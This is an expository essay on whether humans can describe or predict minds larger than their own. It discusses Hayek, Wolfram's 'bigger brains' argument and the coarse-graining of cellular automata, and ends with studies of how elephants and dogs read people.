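# Whether humans can describe the behaviour of minds much larger than their own

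## What a larger mind is, and what it would take to describe one

A larger mind here means one with more concepts, more working memory or more levels of abstraction than the mind trying to describe it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked how much a mind can know about a larger one. The question arises for a child watching its parents, for animals living near people, for a club player facing a chess champion, and for people using computers that do some intellectual work better than they can. Some hold that a human could no more understand a much larger mind than a cat could understand algebra. Others reply that people can say many true and useful things about such a mind without sharing all its concepts.

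A good part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand". *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of what it would mean for a computer to understand something, puts every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is the system doing the understanding and T is its target. A question about understanding a larger mind has to specify both. T could be the mind's next sentence, its plans for the year or the general way it works, and an observer may know a lot about its plans and nothing about its next sentence. The review's examples of S include students doing logic with pencil and paper, and the scientific community as a whole. For a larger mind, S could be one person with no help, a person with a notebook, or a profession working for a century with instruments, and the profession might understand something that the lone person can't.

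### Larger in what respect?

One mind may have concepts that another lacks. A botanist sees nine species in a meadow where a visitor sees grass, but each concept the visitor lacks may be easy to learn once somebody explains it. Working memory, the amount a mind can hold and combine at one time, is a different obstacle. An argument with forty interlocking parts could be too much for a reader who knows every word in it. Writing the parts down helps, up to a point. Minds also differ in the levels of abstraction they can reach, where each level consists of concepts about the concepts below it. Examples are the steps from three apples to the number three, from numbers to a letter that stands for any number, and from single equations to a theory of all equations of some kind. A learner has to learn these levels in order, and nobody knows in advance how far a given learner can go.

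The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the subject differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These forms differ in how hard they are to describe. A speed superintelligence need not have any concepts that people lack, so a patient observer could in principle follow a recording of it, though it would take years. The members of a collective superintelligence may be quite ordinary, like the clerks of a large tax office, and the difficulty is then in describing how they fit together. The cat comparison applies most strongly to quality superintelligence, because that form would involve extra concepts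 and extra levels.

Calling one mind "larger" than another seems to assume a single scale of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is one. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other, so two formulas that are about equally plausible could give the same system very different scores. They also don't think psychology has found a single underlying capacity that could provide the scale. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence, for example, but it is far from clear that this and solving verbal puzzles reflect a single capacity.

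Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect artificial intelligence to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, sometimes within one field. Their main example is programs that label photographs. Researchers can make such a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to that of critics who took the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also have blind spots, as optical illusions show, and the two philosophers list other human weaknesses, including very limited working memory and slow reading.

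This objection does seem to defeat any single ranking of minds, but minds can still be compared in one respect at a time. A mind that can hold fifty items at once has more working memory than a mind that can hold five. Any claim that one mind is larger than another therefore has to say in what respect, and a mind far above people in one respect may well be below them in another. The objection also shows that observers may fail to describe a powerful mind because it is unlike their own, not because of its size. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people find dogs more familiar than octopuses, whose very goals are hard to make out because they live so differently from us. A human mind running a thousand times faster would be formidable but still fairly familiar.

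### Five things an observer can achieve

When a father fills in his tax return beside his six-year-old daughter, he is the larger mind in every sense relevant to the form. He has the concepts it uses, can keep more figures in his head than she can, and can handle rules about other rules.

She knows that the form will be filled in by bedtime and that he will post it, as he did last year. This is *predicting results*, which means knowing how things will end up without knowing the steps, as when someone expects to lose to a chess champion.

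*Predicting acts* is knowing which particular thing the mind will do next. She has no idea which number he will write in the next box, but she might guess that he is about to reach into the shoebox of receipts, since he has done so twenty times already. Success depends a good deal on how finely one divides the acts.

The girl's father has told her that people who earn money give a share of it to pay for schools and roads, and that the form is for working out the share. She now has what the economist Friedrich Hayek called an *explanation of the principle* in *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on theoretical psychology. She knows what kind of process produces the behaviour but cannot derive each instance. She cannot work out what her father owes, but she can say that he would probably owe more if he had earned more.

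*Checking* means establishing that something the larger mind produced is correct, whether or not the checker understands why. The girl can compare the payslip with the form and confirm that he copied the figure correctly. Her ten-year-old brother can check a column's total with a calculator. Neither can tell whether the figures belong in that column, so their checks establish only that the copying and the addition are correct.

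She has also heard the words "deductible expense" so often that she can say them and point to them on the page, but that isn't enough to grasp the concept. *Grasping a concept* means being able to use it oneself in new cases, not only to name or recognise it. She would grasp this one if she could take a receipt nobody had discussed, say for a lamp her father uses both for work and for reading novels, and work out how much of the cost is deductible.

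A person can have one of these achievements without another, so they don't form a ladder with grasping at the top. The brother can check a sum without knowing what taxes are for. An accountant who grasps every concept on the form may fail to predict that the father will give up at nine and watch the football. The girl's guess about the shoebox rests on habit alone. "She doesn't understand the tax return" is therefore true by some of these standards and false by others.

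### Hayek's limit

Hayek argued that no mind can fully explain another mind as complex as itself. If he was right, a smaller mind is even further from fully explaining a larger one.

Hayek treats explanation as model-building. A brain models events using elements whose behaviour it already knows. It can then tell which elements the result depends on and how changing any of them would change the result. Building such a model is a form of classifying, so Hayek asks how complex a classifier has to be. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings it falls under, and a classifier's complexity by the number of different responses it can give. To treat two objects differently whenever they differ under even one heading, the classifier needs a separate response for each combination of headings. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 with three yes-or-no headings to 1,024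 with ten.

He gives two examples. A machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond to many lengths, while each object has only one. A calculating machine whose display stops at 999,999,999 can add 500,000,000 different pairs of numbers to reach that figure, nearly as many to reach the figure below it, and so on down. It can therefore carry out far more distinct calculations than there are numbers it can display.

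From this Hayek concludes that an agent can explain only objects less complex than itself, and that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. He also argues that explaining the mind one piece at a time would not avoid this limit, because each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others. A complete physical explanation of one process would therefore require an explanation of the whole mind.

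The proof depends heavily on how Hayek counts. If one counts parts instead of responses, the gap closes, because ten yes-or-no detectors side by side can tell apart all 1,024 kinds of object that ten yes-or-no headings allow. The argument therefore looks doubtful as a theorem about the size of brains. Hayek's further reason holds up better. A detailed model has to represent what each element would do in many other situations, as well as what it is doing in this one, and a mind smaller than its subject will run out of room. He also argues that a complete picture of the world would have to include a picture of that picture, and so on without end. This regress is less decisive than it sounds, since programmers have written short programs that print their own full text without involving anything infinite.

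Hayek says explicitly that the limit, if one grants it, rules out only an explanation in full detail. People may come to understand in general terms how the brain works. A more complex brain could explain ours, though not itself. He adds that it might run on the same general principles as ours, in which case people would already have an explanation of the principle for a mind larger than their own. He even allows that people who knew the principle might build a machine able to predict what a human brain will do. As with a calculating machine, before it delivered a result they would know only that the result would satisfy certain conditions. Even without a physical explanation, people use what they know of their own minds to understand one another and "in some measure even to predict" what others will conclude.

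Hayek treats the difference between principle and detail as one of degree. A simple model captures one aspect of many cases, and a model that captures more aspects covers fewer cases. Someone who understands clockwork knows that the hands will turn at a constant speed, but could not say, before building a particular clock, exactly where its hands will be at a given moment. Someone with a complete theory of water waves will probably never predict the shape of the next wave at one spot on the ocean.

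Hayek later turned this into a distinction between predicting patterns and predicting particulars. An economist can predict that a price cap set well below the market price will lead to shortages without knowing which customers will go without. In a passage from "Degrees of Explanation" (1955), reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Hayek compares giving the exact second of tomorrow's full moon with saying only that the moon will not be full tomorrow. He insists that both are predictions and that the negative kind may be more valuable. For a traveller, learning that there is no water along the route could matter more than most positive statements.

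Hayek usually said that explanations of very complex things stop short of the particulars because nobody can collect all the facts a model would need. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on his method, draws a separate problem from his work, which is that the theory itself may lack the detail needed for a full explanation, even with all the data. For example, a girl with every receipt in front of her can't calculate the tax if she has only been told that it is "a share for schools and roads". Similarly, people could have a complete record of everything that goes on inside a larger mind and still be unable to explain the particulars of its behaviour.

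### What philosophers ask of understanding

Hayek tested an explanation by whether we can use it to work out how the result would change if an element changed. Philosophers of science now use a similar test, which Chen and colleagues trace to James Woodward. For Woodward, "seeing" or "grasping" how things fit together means being able to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system knows both its actual state and which changes would affect it.

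An example in the review shows why correct answers alone may not be enough. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and is right on 83 per cent of the test. The other uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. It is right on only 76 per cent because the formula ignores air resistance. Scientists who equate understanding with performance will say the table program understands falling more deeply, while those who care about what is inside the program will choose the formula, which captures how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues do not take sides. Woodward's test favours the formula, at least for new cases. To predict a fall on the Moon, the second program needs only a new value of g, whereas a table of observations made on Earth has no entry for the Moon.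 An observer of a larger mind could be in the position of either program. Long familiarity with the mind's habits may give better predictions of its acts than any theory, as long as circumstances stay the same.

Some philosophers also hold that understanding requires something like the ability to imagine. Someone who knows that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth can still gain something from seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. On this view, an observer could do well on several of the five standards and still not understand the larger mind.

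People also disagree about whether an account that is not strictly true can give understanding. Physicists reason about frictionless planes and economists about perfectly rational people, though neither exists. Some think these cases show that a falsehood can help people understand. Others reply that the false part of an idealised account is not the part that helps. This dispute matters less for describing larger minds than one might expect, because both sides agree that idealised accounts can be useful, and any account that a smaller mind can hold will leave a great deal out. The value of such an account depends on the range of what-if questions it answers correctly. The girl's crude account of taxes gives her the right answer about what happens if her father earns more, but she cannot use it to work out what would happen if he earned the same and had another baby.

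## The cat and algebra: Wolfram's argument about bigger brains

In his May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram asks what a brain with far more neurons than ours could do, and whether people could understand it. Wolfram, a physicist by training who designed the Wolfram Language for technical computing, thinks people can say something about minds larger than their own because they now have a general theory of computation, which he believes reaches down to the foundations of physics. He therefore doubts that trying to understand such a mind would be "like asking a cat to understand algebra", as he says one might have expected at the outset. A cat has no theory that covers both its own thinking and algebra.

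Wolfram concludes only that it now seems more plausible that people can discuss minds beyond their own, and he then narrows the question to brains like ours but larger. Someone could accept this and still be unable to follow a single thought of a bigger brain. In Hayek's terms, Wolfram seeks an explanation of the principle.

### The argument

The argument rests on two ideas from Wolfram's earlier work. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if, in general, nobody can find its outcome except by running it step by step. Finding its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of work. A clock, by contrast, allows a shortcut. To find where the hour hand will be in 1,000 hours, one can divide 1,000 by twelve and move the hand forward by the remainder, four hours.

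The other idea is the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Wolfram claims that systems above a fairly low threshold generally carry out computations as sophisticated as any computation can be. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2017) concluded that brains are no more sophisticated in this sense than many natural systems, such as the weather. If so, a bigger brain's advantage over ours would have to lie in which computations it performs and how much it can keep in mind while performing them, not in a stronger kind of computation.

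The argument about bigger brains then runs as follows.

1. The world is full of computationally irreducible processes. An animal that had to simulate its surroundings in full before moving would never move in time.
2. Every irreducible process nevertheless contains regularities, which Wolfram calls "pockets of computational reducibility", and there are infinitely many of them. Each one lets somebody jump ahead to some feature of the outcome without working through the details.
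3. Brains live by such shortcuts. A human brain receives signals from a few million sensors, discards most of what they carry, and decides a few times a second what to do next. The concept "rock" is a shortcut of this kind, because it lets a person treat a great many different images alike.
4. A bigger brain of the same general design would hold more shortcuts and could build taller towers of abstraction from them.
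5. Since it would still work by shortcuts, people could describe it in terms of concepts, language and abstraction, even where they lacked the particular concepts it used.

The earlier steps don't fully support the last one. The shortcuts in steps 2 to 4 are regularities in the world that the brain exploits, but an observer of the brain needs regularities in the brain's own behaviour. The two often go together. A harbour pilot times his departures by the tides, so anyone with a tide table can say roughly when he will leave. An observer who knows only that he goes by "some regularity in the water" has described what he is doing correctly, but cannot say when he will leave. People would be in her position wherever a bigger brain used a shortcut they had not found. Wolfram himself allows that such a brain might look to us like the incomprehensible computation that goes on throughout nature,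 and says only that it "could also be" that we would still manage to talk about what it can do.

### What Wolfram predicts

Wolfram notes that human languages typically have about 30,000 common words, and he guesses that a bigger brain could handle many more, perhaps millions. Its grammar would then be shallower, because single words could replace nested phrases. One word might mean "the cousin who borrows things and has to be reminded". Speakers would communicate faster but take longer to learn the vocabulary, and they would lose some freedom to adjust a meaning by changing one word in a phrase. Wolfram thinks technical jargon already shows these effects.

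He also expects deeper nesting. Adults can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, which limits how far they can follow phrases inside phrases. "The rat the cat the dog chased caught squeaked" is a grammatical English sentence, but most people get lost in it. A brain with more working memory would be able to follow it. This prediction opposes his one about shallower grammar, and he doesn't estimate which effect would be stronger, so a bigger brain's language could be either flatter or more nested than ours and still fit what he wrote.

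Wolfram's most interesting prediction is that a bigger brain might routinely use what he calls higher-order constructs, which are operations on other operations. For example, "do it five times and keep each result" can apply to doubling a number, folding paper or shuffling cards. The Wolfram Language has a command of this kind, NestList, but ordinary languages have few words like it. In Wolfram's experience, people learn such constructs only after months or years of working with particular cases, and usually one level at a time. A bigger brain might also find analogies between fields so far apart that no human knows both. He does not expect it to use sentences that a listener could understand only by running a program, since that would bring irreducibility back into every conversation.

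Wolfram supposes that if we talked to a much larger mind, it could give us a rough version of its thoughts, as adults do for five-year-olds. Beyond that, we would be like a dog listening to a conversation about philosophy and catching an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

Near the end, Wolfram concedes that we may well not recognise what minds beyond ours are doing, and that where we do, we will mostly be looking at the parts that resemble our own minds. This deserves more attention than he gives it, because anyone who studied such a mind would collect a biased sample. A researcher could take the amount of behaviour she had understood as a sign of progress, although she would have recorded only what was easy for a human to recognise. She might also misread some of it, like someone who hears a philosopher say that an idea does not sit well with Kant and takes "sit" literally.

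Wolfram put the limit more bluntly a few months later. In *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, he told the physicist Brian Keating that people are "locked in a kind of prison", according to a Castmagic transcript. The prison is the range of things that human minds can deal with, which is also the range of things they care about. This is compatible with the essay, since prisoners can know a good deal in general terms about what lies outside the walls. But it suggests that he never meant to promise more than this general knowledge.

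### A row of black and white cells

Much of the argument depends on step 2, the claim that irreducible processes still allow shortcuts. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested a version of this claim on some of the simplest systems studied.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight arrangements of colours, and a rule specifies the new colour for each arrangement, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. To number them, Wolfram writes 1 for black and 0 for white, and gives the arrangements 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000 the weights 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A rule's number is the sum of the weights of the arrangements that produce a black cell. Rule 146, for example, is 128 + 16 + 2. Under this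 rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black.

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by watching them run. Some soon settle into a uniform row, some produce repeating or nested patterns, and some look random. In the fourth class, small structures travel along the row and collide in complicated ways. He conjectured that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible. Rule 110, which produces collisions, is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can.

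In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out that physicists seldom want every detail. Someone who wants to know the pressure of a gas does not care where each molecule is. They therefore asked whether an automaton's coarser behaviour might be exactly predictable even when its detailed behaviour is not. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), describes the procedure more fully.

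1. Choose a number N and cut the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a mapping that turns each possible block into a single cell. The mapping must lose information, so at least two different blocks have to become the same cell.
3. Look for a new rule for these single cells that commutes with the mapping. This means that two routes always lead to the same row. On one route, somebody runs the old rule for N ticks and then applies the mapping. On the other, she applies the mapping first and runs the new rule for one tick.
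4. If no new rule does this for every possible starting row, go back and try another mapping or another N.

If A is the old rule, B the new one and P the mapping, then P(Aᴺ(x)) must equal B(P(x)) for every row x, where Aᴺ means N ticks of A. A computer can check this in finite time, even though there are infinitely many rows, because a cell's colour can influence cells at most one step away in each tick. After N ticks, a block's contents therefore depend only on that block and its two neighbours. For blocks of three cells, that leaves 2⁹ = 512 cases to check.

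Israeli and Goldenfeld's example with rule 146 is small enough to work by hand. They cut the row into blocks of three and replace each block with a single cell, which is black if all three cells in the block are black and white otherwise. The new cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Here is the procedure on fifteen cells joined in a ring, so that the last cell is next to the first.

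| Ticks of rule 146 | The fifteen cells | After the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 000 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 000 101 111 100 001 | |
| 3 | 101 000 111 010 010 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The other route is to apply rule 128 once to the mapped starting row, 01110. Only the middle cell is black and has black neighbours on both sides, so the result is 00100, which matches the last line of the table.

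The agreement holds for every starting row. Under rule 146, three neighbouring black cells can come only from five neighbouring black cells one tick earlier, which anyone can check by trying the alternatives. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. So a block is all black after three ticks only if it and both neighbouring blocks started all black, which is what rule 128 requires.

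An observer who used this description could say exactly how each large black patch would shrink and when it would vanish. If a patch started as ten complete black blocks, it would lose one block at each end every three ticks, and no complete block would be left after fifteen. But she could say nothing about the busy pattern in the rest of the row. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in that part, the difference spread without limit, yet the mapped rows stayed identical. Using Rule 128 is therefore a strict form of *predicting results*, because she is always right about one feature of the outcome but has no idea what most of the cells will do.

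Another of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples comes closer to ordinary human concepts. Rule 184 is a toy model of one-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car, a white cell is a gap, and a car moves forward if there is a gap in front of it. They cut the road into blocks of two cells and recorded only how many cars each block held. A new rule with three colours then reproduced the coarse behaviour exactly. Apart from a small effect at the edges of jams, the colours correspond to three categories that drivers already had: empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

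### How much the coarse descriptions contain

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The sixteen they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions under left-right reflection and exchange of colours. They suspected that these rules needed longer blocks than they had the computing power to search. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all mappings between elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells. They found none for the same sixteen rules, and nobody had a method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any block length.

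The figure of 240 is weaker support for Wolfram than it seems, because it includes descriptions that simplify very little. The procedure accepts any mapping that loses some information without sending every block to the same cell. For rule 110, with blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld merged the 64 possible blocks into 63 kinds, which hardly simplifies anything. Longer blocks did better, and at twelve cells they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possibilities.

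Israeli and Goldenfeld could also reduce rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one tick. The pattern 01010 can be present in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If the mapping turns 01010 into a black cell and every other block of five into a white one, the coarse row is entirely white after the first tick. The resulting prediction, that 01010 will not appear, holds for ever. Hayek insisted that negative predictions can be valuable, but an observer learns almost nothing from this one because nobody expected the pattern to appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the case trivial.

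Song and Grochow showed that any reduction to rule 0 amounts to this, because one exists exactly when the automaton never produces some pattern of the given block length. The same holds for rule 255, which turns every cell black. Twelve of the symmetry groups for which they found new reductions reduce to these two rules, and several others reduce to rule 204, which leaves every cell unchanged. So fewer than 240 elementary rules have an informative coarse description, but neither pair of researchers says how many.

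The good examples also come mostly from rules that nobody has proved irreducible, such as Rule 146, which looks random. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule with a proof of universality, and its only reduction to a simple elementary rule was the empty one. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked at larger automata, including a universal one with fourteen colours by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik had left parts of the rule table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with "stay as you are", they found a coarse version with four colours that simply copies itself. It records where three kinds of lasting structure are and leaves out everything that happens between them. Someone watching a computer in this way would know where the components were but not what it was calculating.

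A further difficulty is that irreducibility can be defined in more than one way. Israeli and Goldenfeld treated rule 110 as irreducible because it is universal. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a stricter definition, on which nobody can compute the nth state without following roughly the same path as a step-by-step simulation. They proved that if a system meets this definition, no computation of its nth state can be faster than the simulation. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that a rigorous proof that rule 110 meets the definition is still missing. This gap is probably not serious for Wolfram's purposes, because universality already guarantees that no general method can answer every question about the long-run behaviour of rule 110. A coarse description of rule 110 therefore still describes a system that is partly unpredictable.

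Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried to explain why coarse descriptions are so common when the requirement looks very hard to satisfy. With blocks of two, they found a suitable mapping for about a third of the elementary rules. When they generated four-colour automata at random, they found one about once in 16 million attempts. They argued that the difference arises because a large-scale rule contains very little information. An elementary rule takes eight bits to write down. The table for blocks of two takes 128 bits and the table for blocks of four takes 16,384, but the original eight bits still determine every entry. The bigger tables are therefore highly repetitive, which makes a suitable mapping more likely to exist. In their experiments with random rules, the chance of success approached certainty as the information in the table fell. This happened even when they allowed only mappings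 that split the blocks into two equal groups, which excludes most of the trivial ones. They had strong numerical evidence for their explanation but no proof.

This result supports the claim that simple local rules allow simple large-scale behaviour. It gives less support to the claim that every irreducible process allows it, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's explanation fits a brain poorly. Their automata apply the same few bits of instruction everywhere, but a brain has about 100 trillion connections, by Wolfram's count, and experience has adjusted many of them separately. A brain's large-scale behaviour could therefore contain far more information than that of any automaton they examined.

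Other writers have drawn opposite lessons from irreducibility, and both go too far. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that if reality is an irreducible computation, prediction and control are fundamentally limited. That is correct for full detail, but we can predict one feature of rule 146 perfectly without being able to predict the details. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) treats irreducibility as a failure to find the right variables. Its example of the right variables is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. The law gives the pressure by leaving out the chaotic motion of individual molecules, so it can't predict where any one of them will go.

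*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) observes that Wolfram seems to leave open whether irreducibility belongs to the world or to our way of describing it. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that the answer may depend on how somebody represents a problem. A larger mind with better representations might then find easy what looks irreducible to us, which would make that mind's behaviour harder for us to anticipate.

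### Does a theory of every mind describe any one mind?

The Principle of Computational Equivalence applies to the weather, cats, people and bigger brains alike, so it doesn't describe the differences between them that the cat comparison is about. If the principle is true, the cells in a cat's head perform computations as sophisticated as any, yet the cat still can't learn algebra. The principle alone therefore can't show that a person would understand a bigger brain's thoughts any better than a cat understands algebra.

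A stronger version of the argument from universality does distinguish people from cats. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) holds that human minds can express any possible computation, as a general-purpose computer can, and that learning therefore cannot increase what they can express. One piece of evidence is that many people master formal systems that are provably universal, which cats don't do. If the paper is right, a human being could in principle write down any thought a larger mind could have.

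"In principle" here assumes unlimited time and paper. Wolfram notes that a brain has a fixed number of neurons and very little working memory, so people generally can't run programs in their heads. He uses combinators to show the difference between writing something down and grasping it. Combinators are a notation, more than a century old, that builds everything, including addition, from a few rules for rearranging symbols. Anybody can apply the rules with a pencil, but Wolfram reports that most people find combinators almost impenetrable, and he suspects that all brain-like systems would too. Similarly, a person might copy out a bigger brain's thought in full and be no more able to use it in a new case than the girl with her father's tax form.

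### How much depends on "brain-like"

Wolfram is optimistic only about minds that work as brains do. By this he mostly means minds that turn a large amount of input into a small stream of decisions and have a single thread of experience. Without those restrictions, he says, we are dealing with general computation and cannot expect to say much about what is going on.

A system that turns many inputs into few decisions is not necessarily describable. A machine could read a row of a million black and white cells, run rule 110 on it for a million ticks and answer "yes" if the middle cell ends up black. It would reduce a million inputs to one decision, but nobody knows a shortcut for finding its answers. Wolfram would presumably reply that the machine is not brain-like because it computes for a long time before deciding. That is a fair reply, but it makes his argument depend mainly on a limit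 on how much a mind can compute before it acts. This limit is tight for human brains, because neurons take milliseconds to respond and a person has to decide something several times a second. A mind with much faster parts could compute far more between decisions and would need shortcuts less.

A mind could also be only partly brain-like. Wolfram mentions that language models already use his own software for computations. The model works by shortcuts but the software does not, so an observer who understood every concept in the model might still not be able to predict what the model would do after receiving the software's result.

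*What If We Had Bigger Brains?* has received few direct replies, and those have been informal. In one, the Hacker News commenter necovek disputes the premise that brains process everything in parallel and end up with a single set of actions. People learning tennis have to concentrate on their position, posture and grip, but with practice they do these things in parallel. Wolfram has a partial answer, because he says that training organises some of the brain's unconscious activity so that a person can act without thinking about it. On his account, the player still has one conscious thread. But the essay distinguishes only loosely between one thread of experience and one stream of actions, and the tennis player has several actions under way at once. An observer who described only her conscious decisions would miss most of the skill.

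A less important worry is that a bigger brain may not be a more capable one. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. When the California Institute for Machine Consciousness announced a public conversation about the essay between Wolfram and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, it listed among the questions why elephants are not smarter than humans. Wolfram says the right comparison is between brain size and body size, or the amount of sensory input. It is simpler here to ignore size and ask about a brain with more concepts and more working memory, since that is what his predictions are about.

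### Finding the shortcuts

Even if every irreducible process contains shortcuts, people may not be able to find them. In cellular automata, this difficulty can be measured. There are 2ᴺ possible blocks of N cells, and each can be mapped to black or white, so the number of mappings worth trying is 2 to the power 2ᴺ, minus the two that send every block to the same colour. That gives 14 mappings for blocks of two, 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Trying all the mappings for blocks of seven at one per millisecond, the speed Song and Grochow imagine, would take around 10²⁸ years.

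Song and Grochow's own program ran the search on a laptop. It builds a mapping one block at a time and abandons it as soon as the two routes disagree, so it never examines the many other mappings that share the same mistake. The number of comparisons still grew about tenfold with each cell they added to the block. It also depended heavily on where the search began. In one search with blocks of seven cells, for a mapping from rule 29 to rule 51, two versions of the program needed about 1.35 million and 241,000 comparisons. Starting from the block 1010101, the program needed only 60, but they say they found that starting point by coincidence. They saw no pattern to which mappings succeed.

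All of these searches began with complete knowledge of the rule, which nobody has for a human brain. But people studying a mind have an easier task than Israeli and Goldenfeld had in one respect, because they can settle for a description that is usually right in ordinary circumstances, as everyday psychology is. Still, people developed everyday psychology over a very long time, for minds like their own, with constant chances to ask each other what they meant.

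Using a shortcut can be much easier than finding it. A computer can quickly confirm a proposed mapping for blocks of seven by comparing about two million cases at most. For rule 146 a person doesn't need the computer, because the remark about five black cells is enough. Wolfram thinks education and capacity both matter. Sometimes people only need someone to tell them where the shortcut is. In other cases, using it means finding a way through a network of other shortcuts, and he suspects that only a brain with enough capacity may be able to do this.

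## What animals can and cannot predict about people

Cats and the wild animals near farms and villages lack most human concepts, such as algebra, and the levels of abstraction that people build on them. Yet many cats live with people and rely on them for food, and a wrong guess about a human can be fatal to a wild animal. Researchers have tested some of these animals and found that they know a good deal more about people than their lack of human concepts suggests.

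### Elephants and human voices

In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, elephants compete with Maasai herders for water and grazing. Maasai men sometimes spear elephants, particularly after one has killed a person, but Maasai women take no part. The Kamba, who mostly farm, seldom threaten elephants inside the park. An elephant that could tell these people apart by ear would have some warning before anyone came into view.

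*Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues* (McComb, Shannon and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of whether elephants can tell these things from a human voice. The researchers recorded ten Maasai men, ten Maasai women, ten Kamba men and five Maasai boys saying "Look, look over there, a group of elephants is coming" in their own languages. They hid a loudspeaker behind a screen of palm leaves 50 metres from a family of elephants, played one voice and filmed the reaction. They did this 142 times with 47 families, leaving at least a week between tests of the same family.

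The elephants were more likely to smell the air after hearing a Maasai man than after hearing a Kamba man, with the odds estimated to be between two and twenty times as high. They clearly bunched together faster and more tightly in defence after hearing the Maasai men, but the evidence that they were more likely to bunch at all was borderline. They were also more likely to retreat from Maasai men than from Maasai women or boys.

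When the researchers altered the pitch and resonance of men's voices to match women's, and women's to match men's, the elephants still reacted according to the speaker's real sex. They did not seem to rely on these cues, which people mainly use to tell men from women. McComb and colleagues suggest that the elephants may have used intonation or breathiness. An observer can therefore sort people correctly by signs that people themselves hardly notice.

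The elephants' reactions also suited the danger. In earlier experiments, elephants had often advanced on recordings of lions, which they can drive off as a group. Charging men with spears would be dangerous, and the elephants approached in only one of 32 playbacks of Maasai men. They called audibly in 10 per cent of the tests with human voices, compared with 67 per cent for lions.

This is a form of *predicting results*. The elephants expect harm from certain people without knowing what they are saying or why they might attack. Not knowing why matters when circumstances change. National Geographic's *Elephants Hear Age, Gender, Ethnicity in Human Voices* reports that spearing has declined considerably. The Maasai are now partners in the park and receive compensation when elephants kill their livestock, which removes a motive for revenge. Anyone who understood that motive could have predicted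 that compensation would reduce the danger. An elephant can learn this only by meeting Maasai men without being harmed, and it gets few chances if it runs away each time.

Animals can also make the more dangerous mistake of underestimating people. McComb told National Geographic that elephants avoid familiar dangers well but "can't adapt fast enough" when people start doing something very different, such as using automatic weapons. An elephant that had encountered only spears would have no way to predict how far a rifle can shoot.

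### Does a dog know what someone meant to do?

A dog could benefit from knowing whether a person is keeping food from it on purpose. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 51 pet dogs could tell. An experimenter fed each dog through a gap in a transparent partition, then either pulled the food back and said "ha-ha!", dropped it and said "oops!", or found the gap closed and said "oh!". Each time, the food ended up on her side, where the dog could get it by walking round the partition.

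The researchers expected a dog to wait longer if it thought the experimenter did not want it to have the food. They calculated what share of each dog's total waiting time fell in each of the three conditions. If the dogs made no distinction, the shares would average about 33 per cent each. The average shares were 43 per cent when the experimenter teased the dog, 32 per cent when she was clumsy and 25 per cent when the gap was closed.

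This fits the idea that dogs recognise intentions, but there are simpler explanations. The dogs may have reacted to the different sounds of "ha-ha!" and "oops!", or to other signals the experimenter gave unintentionally, since she knew which condition she was performing. Pet dogs may also have learned not to touch food somebody has pulled away. Schünemann and colleagues discuss these possibilities but could not rule them out.

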